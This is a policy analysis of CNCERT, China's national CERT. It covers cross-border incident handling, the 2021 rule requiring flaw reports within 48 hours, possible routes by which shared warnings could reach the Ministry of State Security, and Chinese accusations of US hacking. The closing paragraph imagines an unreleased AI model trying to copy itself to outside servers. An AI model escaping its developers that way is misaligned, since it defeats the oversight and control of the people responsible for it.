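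Zhao credits CNCERT with helping Microsoft and Peng's company reach the settlement. Microsoft does not mention any mediation in its announcement, though it describes a large role for CNCERT after the settlement. Lemos (2012), in *Microsoft Ends Lawsuit as Chinese Botnet Host Settles*, treated the outcome as a win for Microsoft's own legal and technical campaign. The court order had already given Peng a strong reason to settle. The case is therefore evidence that CNCERT could do useful work once a foreign company had gone to court, but much weaker evidence that it would have acted on an ordinary email.

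It is also uncertain whether the takedown had a lasting effect. CircleID's *Microsoft's takedown of 3322.org* (2012) argued that the takedown was partial and would disrupt the botnet temporarily at best, because Nitol also used other providers. Zhao's slides, from six years later, mention the settlement and the sinkhole but not whether CNCERT identified any of the criminals.

Running the sinkholes also required discretion. According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft wins permanent settlement against Nitol botnet*, the sinkholes that either Microsoft or CNCERT would help run were to log information about the computers that tried to connect. A CERT needs such a log to warn victims, but a spy agency would also find it useful because it lists machines already infected with malware, many of them outside China. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone misused the Nitol logs, but a victim abroad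 would have had almost no way to tell.

### Ten thousand cases in six months

CNCERT says it handled more than ten thousand cross-border incidents with foreign partners in the first half of 2022. They included phishing, malware, software flaws, malicious scanning, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The China Daily account does not define an incident, and the total could vary enormously depending on the definition. In February 2020, for example, CNCERT asked teams in many countries for help with attacks that bounced traffic off more than 500 servers. It could count that as one incident, as one for each country, or as one for each server, in which case twenty such cases would add up to more than ten thousand incidents.

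CNCERT's figures for the APCERT Data Exchanger show that this is a real problem. Zhao reported that teams shared more than 22,000 pieces of information on the platform between November 2012 and September 2016. The monthly average for 2016 was 721, or about 6,500 over the nine months to September. The sixteen teams in his list of recipients received about 6,100 items between them in those months, or roughly 380 each. His totals therefore seem to count deliveries, so that one warning sent to sixteen teams counts sixteen times. Five of the teams received exactly 409 items, which suggests that software sent much of the material on a schedule.

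CNCERT reported just over 400 items on the same platform for all of 2023. Either traffic had fallen sharply or CNCERT had stopped counting the same report more than once.

No outside body appears to check these totals, and the same is probably true of most national teams' totals. Some of CNCERT's neighbours disclose more. In APCERT's report for 2023, JPCERT/CC said it received 65,669 incident reports and broke down the last quarter's by type, with phishing sites making up roughly 70%. Malaysia's team counted 5,917 incidents. CNCERT's chapter describes its conferences, drills and publications but doesn't give a number of incidents.

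The most useful figures for a foreign government would be the share of its requests that CNCERT meets and how quickly it meets them, but CNCERT has published neither. Ten thousand handled cases could be nearly everything that foreign teams asked for or a small part of it, and some were CNCERT's own requests to others. Foreign teams have not complained publicly, but they have little to gain from embarrassing a counterpart whose help they will need again.

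A foreign team could measure the response rate itself, but it would have to account for the many phishing pages that disappear within days whether or not anyone reports them. For example, it could report 200 phishing pages on Chinese servers to their hosting companies, and report a random half of them to CNCERT as well. If 80 of the 100 pages reported to CNCERT are gone within a day, compared with 50 of the others, CNCERT's involvement probably removed about 30 pages that would otherwise still have been up. Several national teams could pool their results privately, which would spare CNCERT embarrassment and give it less reason to treat the exercise as hostile.

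### Easy cases and hard ones

Even an excellent result would mainly show that CNCERT is competent and reachable, because it normally loses nothing by telling the truth about phishing and botnets. The Nitol case was slightly awkward for China because it exposed a trade in counterfeit software and a Chinese company that had long tolerated malware, but it did not implicate any part of the government.

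People who run incident channels reasonably argue that routine use keeps a channel working. A team that exchanges phishing reports every week knows which email address the other side checks, which file formats it can open and who is on duty during the Lunar New Year. If two governments save their channel for a catastrophe, they may find out only then that their contact has retired. Small cases are therefore worth exchanging, even if they are no evidence of candour.

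The Data Exchanger is a channel that falls short of this. To receive encrypted messages through the platform, a team must first upload a PGP key, which others use to scramble messages so that only that team can read them. In 2018 Zhao reported that 28 teams had registered and 23 had uploaded keys. By 2023, 31 teams had registered but still only 23 had keys, so eight could not receive confidential messages through the platform.

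Foreign teams could also use routine work to test CNCERT's candour by including some harder requests. A team might ask about an intrusion from Chinese addresses that looked like the work of a state agency, and compare the answer with those it gets about phishing. Most national teams, including America's, would probably be evasive about their own spies, so a fair comparison would put similar questions to several countries. If CNCERT sometimes confirmed an awkward fact that the foreign team already knew from other evidence, that would be better evidence of candour than its help with many more phishing cases.

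## Who controls CNCERT, and who sees what it is told?

Suppose a foreign CERT finds a flaw in a program that companies in China and many other countries use to run AI models. No fix exists yet, and an attacker who knew about the flaw could copy the models. The CERT writes to CNCERT in confidence and asks it to warn the Chinese companies quietly. The CERT uses a Traffic Light Protocol label to ask the officers who read the message to limit sharing, but those officers must also obey their superiors and the law.

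CNCERT answers to the CAC, which is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership, according to a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. CNCERT does not seem to have published any rule that would let it withhold a foreign team's message from the CAC.

CNCERT also has an older tie to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversaw it until 2018. MIIT rules from 2009 had CNCERT collect, analyse and publish internet security information on the ministry's behalf, and listed it among the organisations that had to report such information. That arrangement may have lapsed when CNCERT moved to the CAC. Since 2021, however, MIIT has had a much stronger claim to information about unfixed software flaws.

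### The 48-hour rule

In July 2021 MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued rules on flaws in software and hardware. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in one of its products has had two days to report it to a platform run by MIIT. A company that refuses to comply, or whose failure has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the person in charge faces a smaller one, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). The two-day deadline still appears in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

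MIIT must then share the reports with the police ministry and CNCERT, as Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A warning sent to CNCERT from abroad could also reach MIIT. CNCERT did not make the faulty program, so the two-day duty does not clearly bind it. But if CNCERT warns a Chinese company that sells a product containing the program, that company has two days to tell MIIT. Two ministries could therefore know about the flaw before anyone has fixed it, without anyone breaking a rule. The foreign team could not avoid this by writing to the Chinese company directly, because the same deadline would apply.

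It is less clear who else has to report. Duan and Xie apply the deadline to suppliers and say the rules only encourage outsiders to report, while Chambers applies it to network operators as well. The authorities seem to interpret the requirement broadly. Cary and Del Rosso cite Alibaba Cloud, which found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide. The company told the program's volunteer developers but not MIIT, and Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with it in December 2021.

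Many AI warnings would fall outside these rules. A report that a model deceived its testers, or that thieves have copied a model's files, does not by itself describe a security flaw in a product. The rules would cover a flaw in the software that runs the model or controls access to it.

The rules also limit what a foreign team can expect in return. They bar organisations that collect information about flaws from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. This ban appears to cover CNCERT, which runs a database of flaws. If a Chinese researcher told CNCERT about a flaw in an American AI company's software, CNCERT could tell the company but probably not CISA.

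Much of the rest is ordinary good practice. Suppliers must fix flaws, tell their customers and keep a channel open for reports. The general ban on publishing details before a fix is ready resembles what many Western researchers do voluntarily. Cary and Del Rosso also think the system probably helps Chinese defenders, because security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a fix came out. They could not confirm that the companies have this access.

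### Two databases with similar names

CNCERT runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD). The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) runs the similarly named China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). *Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards's analysis for the security company Bitsight, says that CNVD exists to catalogue flaws and warn defenders, while the MSS oversees CNNVD and uses it to support hacking.

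The evidence about CNNVD goes back at least to 2017, when Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* found signs of a formal process in which the MSS probably assessed the most dangerous flaws for its own use before CNNVD published them. In 2022, *China's Cyber Capabilities*, by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, stated flatly that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government.

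CNNVD also relies on security companies, whose number grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 researchers to look for flaws, and must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for every tier and got 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year. These totals are what the MSS requires, and the companies may deliver more or less.

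CNVD's routine work looks much more like that of an ordinary CERT. Its bulletin for 11–17 November 2024 records 19,639 newly found flaws, nearly 90% of them from Vulbox, a commercial platform that pays researchers. CNVD passed 1,176 cases to CNCERT's regional branches, 73 to the response team for universities, seven to telecoms operators, and five to banks, energy companies and similar organisations. It also warned suppliers, including the Chinese arms of Siemens and Toshiba and the Swedish camera maker Axis. It sent another 22 cases, about the websites of central ministries, to a higher coordinating body not named in the bulletin.

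Many companies support both CNVD and CNNVD. Cary and Del Rosso found that 17 of the 26 companies that gave CNVD technical support also supported CNNVD, as did 48 of the 103 companies on the membership lists they obtained for MIIT's databases. A researcher at one of these companies could learn of a flaw through CNVD and pass it to the MSS without any official link between the two databases.

### From CNCERT to the MSS

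Cary and Del Rosso also found a more direct route. They worked from public documents, including the 2021 rules, CNVD's charter, CNCERT's annual report for 2020 and archived web pages. They could not access MIIT's platform, which is open only to Chinese citizens with a Chinese telephone number.

CNVD sends details of flaws to a group of "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to use them to protect their customers. The group's members included the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, which oversees CNNVD, and Beijing TopSec, a contractor for China's military with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. Another member was a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies attack and defence by advanced hacking groups. A supplier's report to MIIT could therefore reach CNCERT and, through CNVD, an office of the MSS.

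This is good evidence that the MSS had access to CNVD's reports, but weaker evidence that it used them for hacking. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with ties to hacking would be "negligent" not to use what they receive. That seems likely, but it is an inference from motive. They also cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft found Chinese state hackers using more *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and called the 2021 rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data does not make a trend, but their conclusion still relies on the increase.

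Cary and Del Rosso could not establish whether messages from foreign CERTs are passed on the same way, because CNCERT's agreements with those teams were not available. When they asked CNCERT for comment, it pointed them to its page of press releases. CNCERT may keep partners' messages separate from CNVD, but a foreign team has no way to check.

### What later work adds

Later research has tested another of the study's claims, that the 2021 rules made flaws disappear from public view. From 2018 to 2020, CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but in 2022 it published only ten. Cary and Del Rosso took this as a sign that MIIT was not telling suppliers about the flaws, since CNVD would otherwise have published them once the suppliers issued fixes. A foreign company also told them that it was reporting its own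 flaws to MIIT but that MIIT was not sending it any.

The fall may not have lasted. A weekly CNVD bulletin from November 2024 lists ten flaws in industrial control systems, as many as in all of 2022. But one week is too short to show a trend, and some of those flaws were already public elsewhere.

Edwards (2026) compared both Chinese databases with CVE, the catalogue of flaws that most of the world uses. After the rules took effect, CNVD became slower to add flaws that were missing from CVE, and since late 2021 it has not published any flaw before CVE did. This fits the idea that officials were keeping flaws from the public, but Edwards also suggests that CNVD may have become better at matching its entries to CVE, and that some flaws affect products that hardly anyone uses in the West. He thinks the explanation is probably a mix of these. CNNVD slowed down nearly a year before the rules,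 so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD*, are more sceptical. They compared more than 500,000 entries from American, Japanese and Chinese databases and attributed the changes since 2020 to different roles and priorities, not to a change of intent about disclosure. But they used only published entries, which cannot show what was withheld. They also mistakenly name CNITSEC, rather than CNCERT, as CNVD's operator, which erases the distinction between CNCERT and the MSS.

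This later work doesn't disprove the route from CNCERT to the MSS's Beijing office, but it doesn't show that the route still exists either. CNVD may have changed its list of recipients since 2023, though TopSec, at least, was still reporting flaws to it in November 2024.

The MSS-linked centre has meanwhile begun to collect other kinds of warning. CNITSEC's *国家网络威胁信息汇聚共享技术平台（CNTISP）企业参与章程*, dated May 2025, sets the rules for a platform on which Chinese security companies share indicators of compromise. Members must share the foreign threats they find, search their own networks for threats that others report, and send back the results. The stated aim is to catch advanced hacking groups, and that is legitimate defensive work. But if CNCERT gave a company addresses from a foreign team's warning, and the company found the same addresses in its own records, it could report them to CNITSEC as its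 own discovery. If the attackers worked for the MSS, the ministry would then learn that a foreign government had noticed them.

### The National Intelligence Law

So far the MSS has not had to ask CNCERT for anything. If it did, Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law would apply, which requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need from state bodies, organisations and citizens.

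Lawyers disagree about how far this law compels anyone. Huawei's lawyers told American regulators in 2018 that it did not let the state order a company to build secret access into its equipment. They could point to the words "in accordance with the law", and to Article 8, which tells intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Critics such as Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, reply that such limits mean little when the courts answer to the Party. No Chinese court is publicly known to have upheld a company's refusal to help the intelligence services. Others think Article 7 gets too much attention, because officials could pressure a company even without it.

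The dispute is mainly about private companies and matters less for CNCERT. Even if Huawei's lawyers are right, CNCERT works for the CAC, a Party and state body, and the MSS could send its request through the CAC. The duty of secrecy may matter more to a foreign partner. If CNCERT handed over a message at the MSS's request, its officers probably could not tell the sender, so a friendly officer's silence is not evidence that the message stayed within CNCERT.

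### Microsoft cuts back its early warnings

Microsoft has faced the same problem with private Chinese companies. Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can protect their customers as soon as the fixes come out. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program in 2025.

That summer hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents at work. The victims included at least half a dozen US government agencies, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The timing raised suspicion of a leak, because Microsoft had told members of its programme about the problem on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and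 the attacks began on 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro called a leak from a member "the likeliest scenario", according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025). He also noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, which is evidence of who attacked but little evidence of how they learned of the flaws.

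Nobody has publicly identified a member that leaked, and none of the reports cited here accuses CNCERT. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had investigated a possible leak and then reduced Chinese companies' access. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025) said Microsoft "evidently" found leaks, but gave no evidence beyond the new limits. The hackers might have found the flaws themselves. A leak could also have started elsewhere, since ProPublica reported that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years.

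China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details. It said China opposes hacking, as well as "smears and attacks" on China under the excuse of cybersecurity.

But Microsoft had suspected Chinese companies before. In 2012 it blamed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement and leaking a Windows flaw. In 2021 Microsoft investigated at least two Chinese companies after attacks on its Exchange email software.

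Under the new limits, Microsoft gives companies in countries with mandatory reporting laws only general information, six hours before fixes come out, and no sample code showing how an attack would work. Other members can earn access five days ahead. If the two-day duty applied to a Chinese member with five days' notice, it would have to tell MIIT three days before the fix. With six hours' notice, its deadline would fall 42 hours after the fix. A Chinese company that has never leaked anything gets the same treatment as one that has. This is unfair to the honest company but understandable, since Microsoft can check a country's reporting laws much more easily than it can detect a leak.

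### Are Britain and the United States different?

A Chinese official could fairly reply that Western teams also have close ties to intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which also hacks foreign targets. CISA is a civilian agency, but it regularly issues joint warnings with the National Security Agency (NSA), America's counterpart to GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also required CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, to pass indicators of compromise automatically to several other federal agencies, including the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

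Western agencies also want flaws for their own hacking. The NSA kept a serious Windows flaw to itself for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in 2017 other hackers built the tool into WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes a later Atlantic Council report that urges Washington to strengthen its supply of such tools.

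The differences lie in how governments get hold of flaws, and in who can object to what they do next.

| | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do suppliers have to report new flaws to the government? | Yes, within two days | Generally no | Generally no |
| Is there a published procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret? | None known | Yes, since 2018 | Yes, since 2017 |
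| Can a company fight an intelligence agency's demand in court? | No known successful case | Yes, in a special tribunal | Yes, though often in secret |

The European Union makes reporting compulsory too. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw, but only if attackers are already exploiting it. China's rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are the most useful to a spy.

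The published procedures are a modest safeguard. In both countries, officials presume that they should tell the supplier about a flaw, then weigh that against reasons for keeping it secret. Both procedures have exceptions, including some for flaws that came from foreign partners. In its report for 2023, the American government said that it disclosed 39 flaws, but not how many it kept secret. Courts would do little for a foreign CERT, because they mainly protect companies and people at home. CNCERT would mostly have to trust GCHQ not to misuse any confidential warning it sent the NCSC.

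For a single message from abroad, then, the difference is one of degree. China's system for collecting reports of unfixed flaws comes closer to a difference in kind, because the law requires such reports, they have a documented route to an intelligence agency, and no published rule governs what that agency may do with them.

The two agencies also differ in how openly they can disagree with their governments. In November 2020 CISA's director, Chris Krebs, publicly contradicted President Trump's claims of election fraud, and Trump fired him. A CISA director can lose his job for showing independence, but Krebs was able to speak out, and the public could see that he was fired for it. There is no comparable public case at CNCERT.

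### How much discretion to expect

A foreign team that tells CNCERT about an unfixed software flaw should assume that the MSS can find out, because there is a documented route by which the information could reach it without anyone breaking Chinese law. There is no evidence that other messages, such as a report that a model has been behaving dangerously, are routinely shared with the MSS. The CAC could still demand them, and the MSS could ask for them.

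CNCERT can probably answer routine requests and get a phishing page taken down without asking its superiors, but no public evidence suggests that it could refuse an order to hand over a foreign partner's message. On the available evidence, it fails the test of independence, and whether it keeps the message confidential depends on what its superiors want.

CNCERT could improve its case by publishing a list of the organisations that now receive CNVD's reports, with the MSS's Beijing office no longer on it. An agency that was helping the MSS collect software flaws would find that hard to do honestly, because it would have to stop sending the office those reports. A false list could be exposed, since Cary and Del Rosso found the original recipients in public documents.

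## What have CNCERT and other Chinese bodies accused the United States of?

CNCERT's superiors can also influence what it says about other governments. On 18 December 2024 it published a notice blaming a suspected American intelligence agency for hacking two Chinese organisations. This seems to be the first time CNCERT itself accused US intelligence of a specific attack. Other Chinese bodies had made such accusations before and have published most of the later ones. Press reports often confuse these bodies with each other, which makes CNCERT seem to accuse the United States more often than it does.

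### Who publishes the accusations

CNCERT is most easily confused with the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC). Their English names are similar and both warn the public about malware, but CVERC answers to the Ministry of Public Security, while CNCERT answers to the CAC. CVERC publishes its routine notices through the WeChat account of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau. In one, reprinted in 中国科技网's *速查！7月流行计算机病毒当心中招* (2026), CVERC warned that criminals were disguising malware as AI apps and summer courses, and were sending fake company notices about layoffs. Any CERT might issue a warning like this, but foreign CERTs deal with CNCERT, not CVERC, through FIRST and APCERT.

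CVERC usually publishes its accusations with a national antivirus laboratory and 360, a large private security company. 360 has a commercial interest in showing that it can catch American spies, though it also studies many other hackers. 360's *2025年全球高级持续性威胁（APT）研究报告*, its review of state-backed hacking in 2025, has about four pages on North America and fourteen on the Korean peninsula. Antiy, a smaller company from Harbin, has published its own analyses of American hacking tools since 2015.

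The Cybersecurity Association of China is formally an industry association, but the CAC supervises both it and CNCERT, which probably explains why the Association has published cases that CNCERT investigated. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) makes its accusations mainly on WeChat. City police forces answer to their local governments and to the Ministry of Public Security, and unlike CNCERT they can put people on a wanted list. The Foreign Ministry does not investigate cases itself, but its spokespeople repeat the accusations at press briefings.

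The table lists the main accusations from 2022 to 2025.

| Date | Publisher | Alleged victim | Alleged attacker | CNCERT's part | American reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | CVERC, with 360 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | The NSA's hacking unit | None known | None known |
| July 2023 | Wuhan authorities, citing CVERC and 360 | Wuhan's earthquake monitoring centre | A foreign government's hackers; state media pointed to the US | None known | None known |
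| April, July and October 2024 | CVERC, the antivirus laboratory and 360 | The US Congress and public, allegedly deceived about Volt Typhoon | US government agencies | None known | Washington went on blaming China |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | CNCERT | A materials institute and an energy technology company | An unnamed US intelligence agency | Investigator and publisher | No immediate reply from the NSA or Cyber Command |
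| 3 and 15 April 2025 | CVERC, then Harbin police | The Asian Winter Games and infrastructure nearby | The NSA and three alleged agents | None known | None known |
| 28 April 2025 | Cybersecurity Association | A supplier of cryptography products | An unnamed US intelligence agency | Found and handled the attack | None known |
| 1 August 2025 | Cybersecurity Association | Two defence companies | An unnamed US intelligence agency | Unclear | None known |
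| 19 October 2025 | MSS | National Time Service Center | The NSA | Published a technical report | The NSA neither confirmed nor denied it |
| November 2025 | CVERC | A bitcoin mining pool | State-level hackers, possibly American | None known | Prosecutors described a lawful seizure |

### The years before CNCERT joined in

At first, Chinese companies made the detailed accusations. In March 2020, 360 said the CIA had spent eleven years hacking Chinese aviation companies, research institutes and other targets. In February 2022, Pangu Lab, a Chinese research group, described a hidden program that it attributed to the NSA. The government itself had rarely disclosed specific attacks, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022).

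This changed in September 2022, when CVERC accused the NSA of "tens of thousands of malicious attacks" on Chinese targets in recent years. The main case concerned Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. CVERC and 360 blamed Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, and named Rob Joyce as its head. Joyce had already spoken publicly in that role in 2016, so naming him revealed little.

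In July 2023, officials in Wuhan said that CVERC and 360 had found malware on equipment at the city's earthquake monitoring centre. They blamed hackers backed by a foreign government, and state media soon pointed to the United States. The equipment collected data on how strongly the ground shook at different places, which could have military value, according to Chinese commentators, because it might reveal what lies underground.

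In its three reports of 2024, CVERC made a different kind of accusation, one that involved no Chinese victim. The United States and its allies say that Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American infrastructure. CVERC and its partners replied that US agencies had invented this story to deceive Congress and taxpayers. The third report also described Marble, a set of American software tools that they said could make an attack look like someone else's work. China Daily's editorial *Look who spies and puts the blame on others* (2024) endorsed the claim and attributed the report to "Chinese cybersecurity departments". A reader who had never heard of CVERC could easily take that phrase to include CNCERT.

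### CNCERT accuses US intelligence

CNCERT had previously published figures on where attacks came from. In March 2022, for example, it said foreign groups, mostly using American internet addresses, had taken over Chinese computers and used them to attack Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. But an address only shows where a computer is, and a hacker anywhere can rent a computer in the United States. CNCERT did not name an American agency then.

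In its December 2024 notice, CNCERT described two thefts of commercial secrets, one from an institute that designs advanced materials and the other from a large company in "smart energy" and digital information. It did not name the victims or the US agency allegedly responsible. CNCERT used the word "suspected" for both cases, according to Global Times' *CNCERT handles two US cyberattacks targeting major Chinese tech firm, institution* (2024). The Global Times is a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily.

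CNCERT published a longer report on each case on 17 January 2025. Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025) describes the attack on the materials institute. On 19 August 2024 the attackers used a flaw in its document management system to steal an administrator's password. Two days later they logged in and installed a program to collect files and a backdoor to send them abroad. Both ran only in the computer's memory, so a scan of the hard drive would have missed them. In November the attackers used the system's software updates to put malware on 276 of the institute's computers. The malware searched for files containing keywords about the institute's work. The attackers came back three times that month with different keywords and took 4.98 gigabytes in all.

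At the energy company, the attackers used two flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to take over the mail server. From there they reached more than 30 other devices, including the computers of three network administrators. They disguised one of their programs as part of the messaging app WeChat and stole 1.03 gigabytes of data from the company's development projects.

On Huanqiu, the Global Times's Chinese-language website, the Chinese title of this second report calls the incident a US cyberattack, without the word "suspected". According to that copy, CNCERT published the report to help countries and organisations worldwide detect and prevent American attacks. CERTs often publish details of attacks for this purpose. The January reports would have helped much more than the December notice, because they described the attackers' methods and listed internet addresses.

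CNCERT didn't name the two victims, which is also normal for a CERT. Companies are more willing to report an intrusion if they don't expect it to become public, and the fact that CNCERT protected them should somewhat reassure a foreign partner. But without the names, journalists and outside investigators can't ask the victims whether CNCERT's account is true.

CyberScoop asked the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber defence command, to comment on the December notice, but neither replied immediately, according to *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*. The State Department had not acknowledged the allegations either, according to SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms*. China's Foreign Ministry addressed the January reports on the day they appeared. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun urged Washington to stop cyberattacks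 and the theft of intellectual property, according to Liu's *China urges U.S. to immediately cease malicious cyber attacks*, published by the state news agency Xinhua.

### Cases that the Cybersecurity Association published

On 28 April 2025 the Cybersecurity Association published a report on CNCERT's next case, an attack on a large supplier of commercial cryptography, the kind that protects bank payments. Huanqiu reported that CNCERT had found the attack and dealt with it. The attackers got in through a flaw, not yet public, in software the supplier used to keep track of its customers. Between March and September 2024 they took 950 megabytes of data from a system with more than 8,000 customer files and 10,000 contracts, some of them with government departments. They also began to attack the system that held the code for the supplier's products. The code could be more useful to a spy than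 the contracts, because it might reveal weaknesses in the cryptography that the customers relied on.

The Association published two cases of attacks on the defence sector on 1 August. In the first, attackers controlled a military contractor's email server from July 2022 to July 2023, again through a flaw in Exchange, and stole the emails of eleven executives. In the second, from July to November 2024, they infected more than 300 devices at a company working on communications and satellite internet, and searched for terms such as "military network".

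Accounts of these two cases differ on what CNCERT did. Cao (2025), in *Military industrial sectors targeted by US cyberattacks*, attributed the disclosure to the Association. Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors*, which cites the Russian outlet Sputnik, credited CNCERT with reporting an increase in attacks and cited the Association on the attackers' aims. CNCERT may well have investigated both cases, as it did the cryptography case, but it did not clearly put its name to the accusation.

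CNCERT has not explained why it let the Association publish its findings. It may have wanted to protect its relations with foreign teams, who could more easily ignore accusations from an industry association. Or the CAC may have chosen the Association to handle publicity. CNCERT published under its own name again in October, so it had not given up public accusations.

### The Winter Games and the wanted list

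On 3 April 2025, CVERC reported attacks on the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, held that February in the northern city of Harbin, and on important infrastructure in the surrounding province. CVERC said most of the attacks came from the United States, the Netherlands and other places abroad, according to a copy of the report on 网易, a Chinese news portal. The location an attack comes from does not by itself show that a government was responsible.

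Twelve days later, Harbin's police blamed the NSA and put three of its alleged agents on a wanted list. Chen, Master and Lee reported in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that state media published the three names and that China said it had raised the matter with Washington. The police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. The United States had been naming individual Chinese suspects since 2014, when it indicted five military officers for hacking. Suspects named by either country are very unlikely to stand trial, but they can no longer travel safely to many places.

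CVERC counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems alone. The Association counted just over 600 attacks by foreign state groups on important Chinese organisations in all of 2024. *Report details onslaught of cyberattacks* (Jiang, 2025) reports that 360 counted more than 1,300 advanced attacks on China that year. CVERC's figure probably includes automatic probes of the kind that reach every large website, while the other two count attacks by organised groups. The figures therefore can't be used to compare the NSA's activity in Harbin with that of foreign states in the rest of China.

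### The National Time Service Center

The MSS made its best-known accusation on 19 October 2025, when it said the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center, which generates China's standard time and supplies it to banks, power companies, telecoms operators and the armed forces. According to Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), the MSS said the NSA first stole information from the phones of the centre's staff in 2022, through a flaw in the messaging service of an unnamed foreign brand. In 2023 and 2024, the NSA allegedly used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against several of the centre's internal networks and tried to get into an important timing system.

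Computers in different places need to agree on the time to do things such as put bank transactions in the right order. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, warned that an attack on the centre could cause power cuts, stop transport and make rocket launches fail. The MSS did not say that any of these had happened.

The MSS said it had evidence but included none in its post. CNCERT published a technical report on the case that also blamed the NSA. CNCERT was therefore giving technical support to the MSS's accusation, not making an independent one. The MSS is the intelligence service that could gain access to some of the warnings about software flaws from CNCERT's partners.

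An NSA official said the agency would neither confirm nor deny allegations about its operations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025). When the Associated Press asked the US Embassy about the accusation, the embassy did not address it and called Chinese hacking the most active and persistent threat to the American government and companies.

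### The stolen bitcoin

CVERC's November 2025 report dealt with roughly 127,000 bitcoin that someone took from LuBian in December 2020. LuBian was a *mining pool*, whose members combine their computers to earn new bitcoin and share it. In October 2025, American prosecutors announced that the government held a similar number of coins, then worth about $15 billion. They said the coins were the proceeds of fraud by Chen Zhi, a businessman in Cambodia, and asked a court to let the government keep them.

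CVERC concluded that these were the LuBian coins, that the original theft looked like the work of a state-level hacking group, and that the US government might have been behind it. The prosecutors had not said how the government obtained the private keys, the secret codes that control the coins. The government could have got them through the theft, as CVERC suggested, or from someone else years later.

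### Few new cases in 2026

CNCERT does not seem to have published a new case against the United States in 2026. The Foreign Ministry has still raised the subject, mostly when answering American accusations. In July, after reports that the United States and Paraguay had found Chinese hackers in Paraguay's government networks, the spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of "systemic global cyber attacks", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). He did not describe a new attack. On 27 August he brought up the time centre again, a day after the NSA (2026) and the FBI jointly warned about QTFY, a hacking group with links to China.

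In *China rejects US cyber smear*, Feng (2026) reported further claims from 360 and from an expert whom the Global Times did not name. The expert said two groups were operating from the United States. One, NightEagle, had allegedly spied since 2023 on Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and later on industries adopting large AI models. The Chinese security company Qi An Xin had already described NightEagle in July 2025. The other group, UTG-Q-020, allegedly broke into government contractors and used that access to reach large numbers of government office computers. 360 said "North American" groups had attacked Chinese energy, telecoms and transport operators in 2025. Neither source named an American agency as the employer of these groups, although 360 repeated that its work on the Harbin case had led to the NSA.

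360 had also traced attacks on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025 to American addresses. Such accusations about AI could complicate the exchange of warnings. If an American agency told CNCERT that a Chinese company's unreleased model had tried to copy itself to outside servers, Chinese officials who believe American spies are inside their AI companies would want to know how the agency found out. They might spend the first hours looking for the spies instead of the model.

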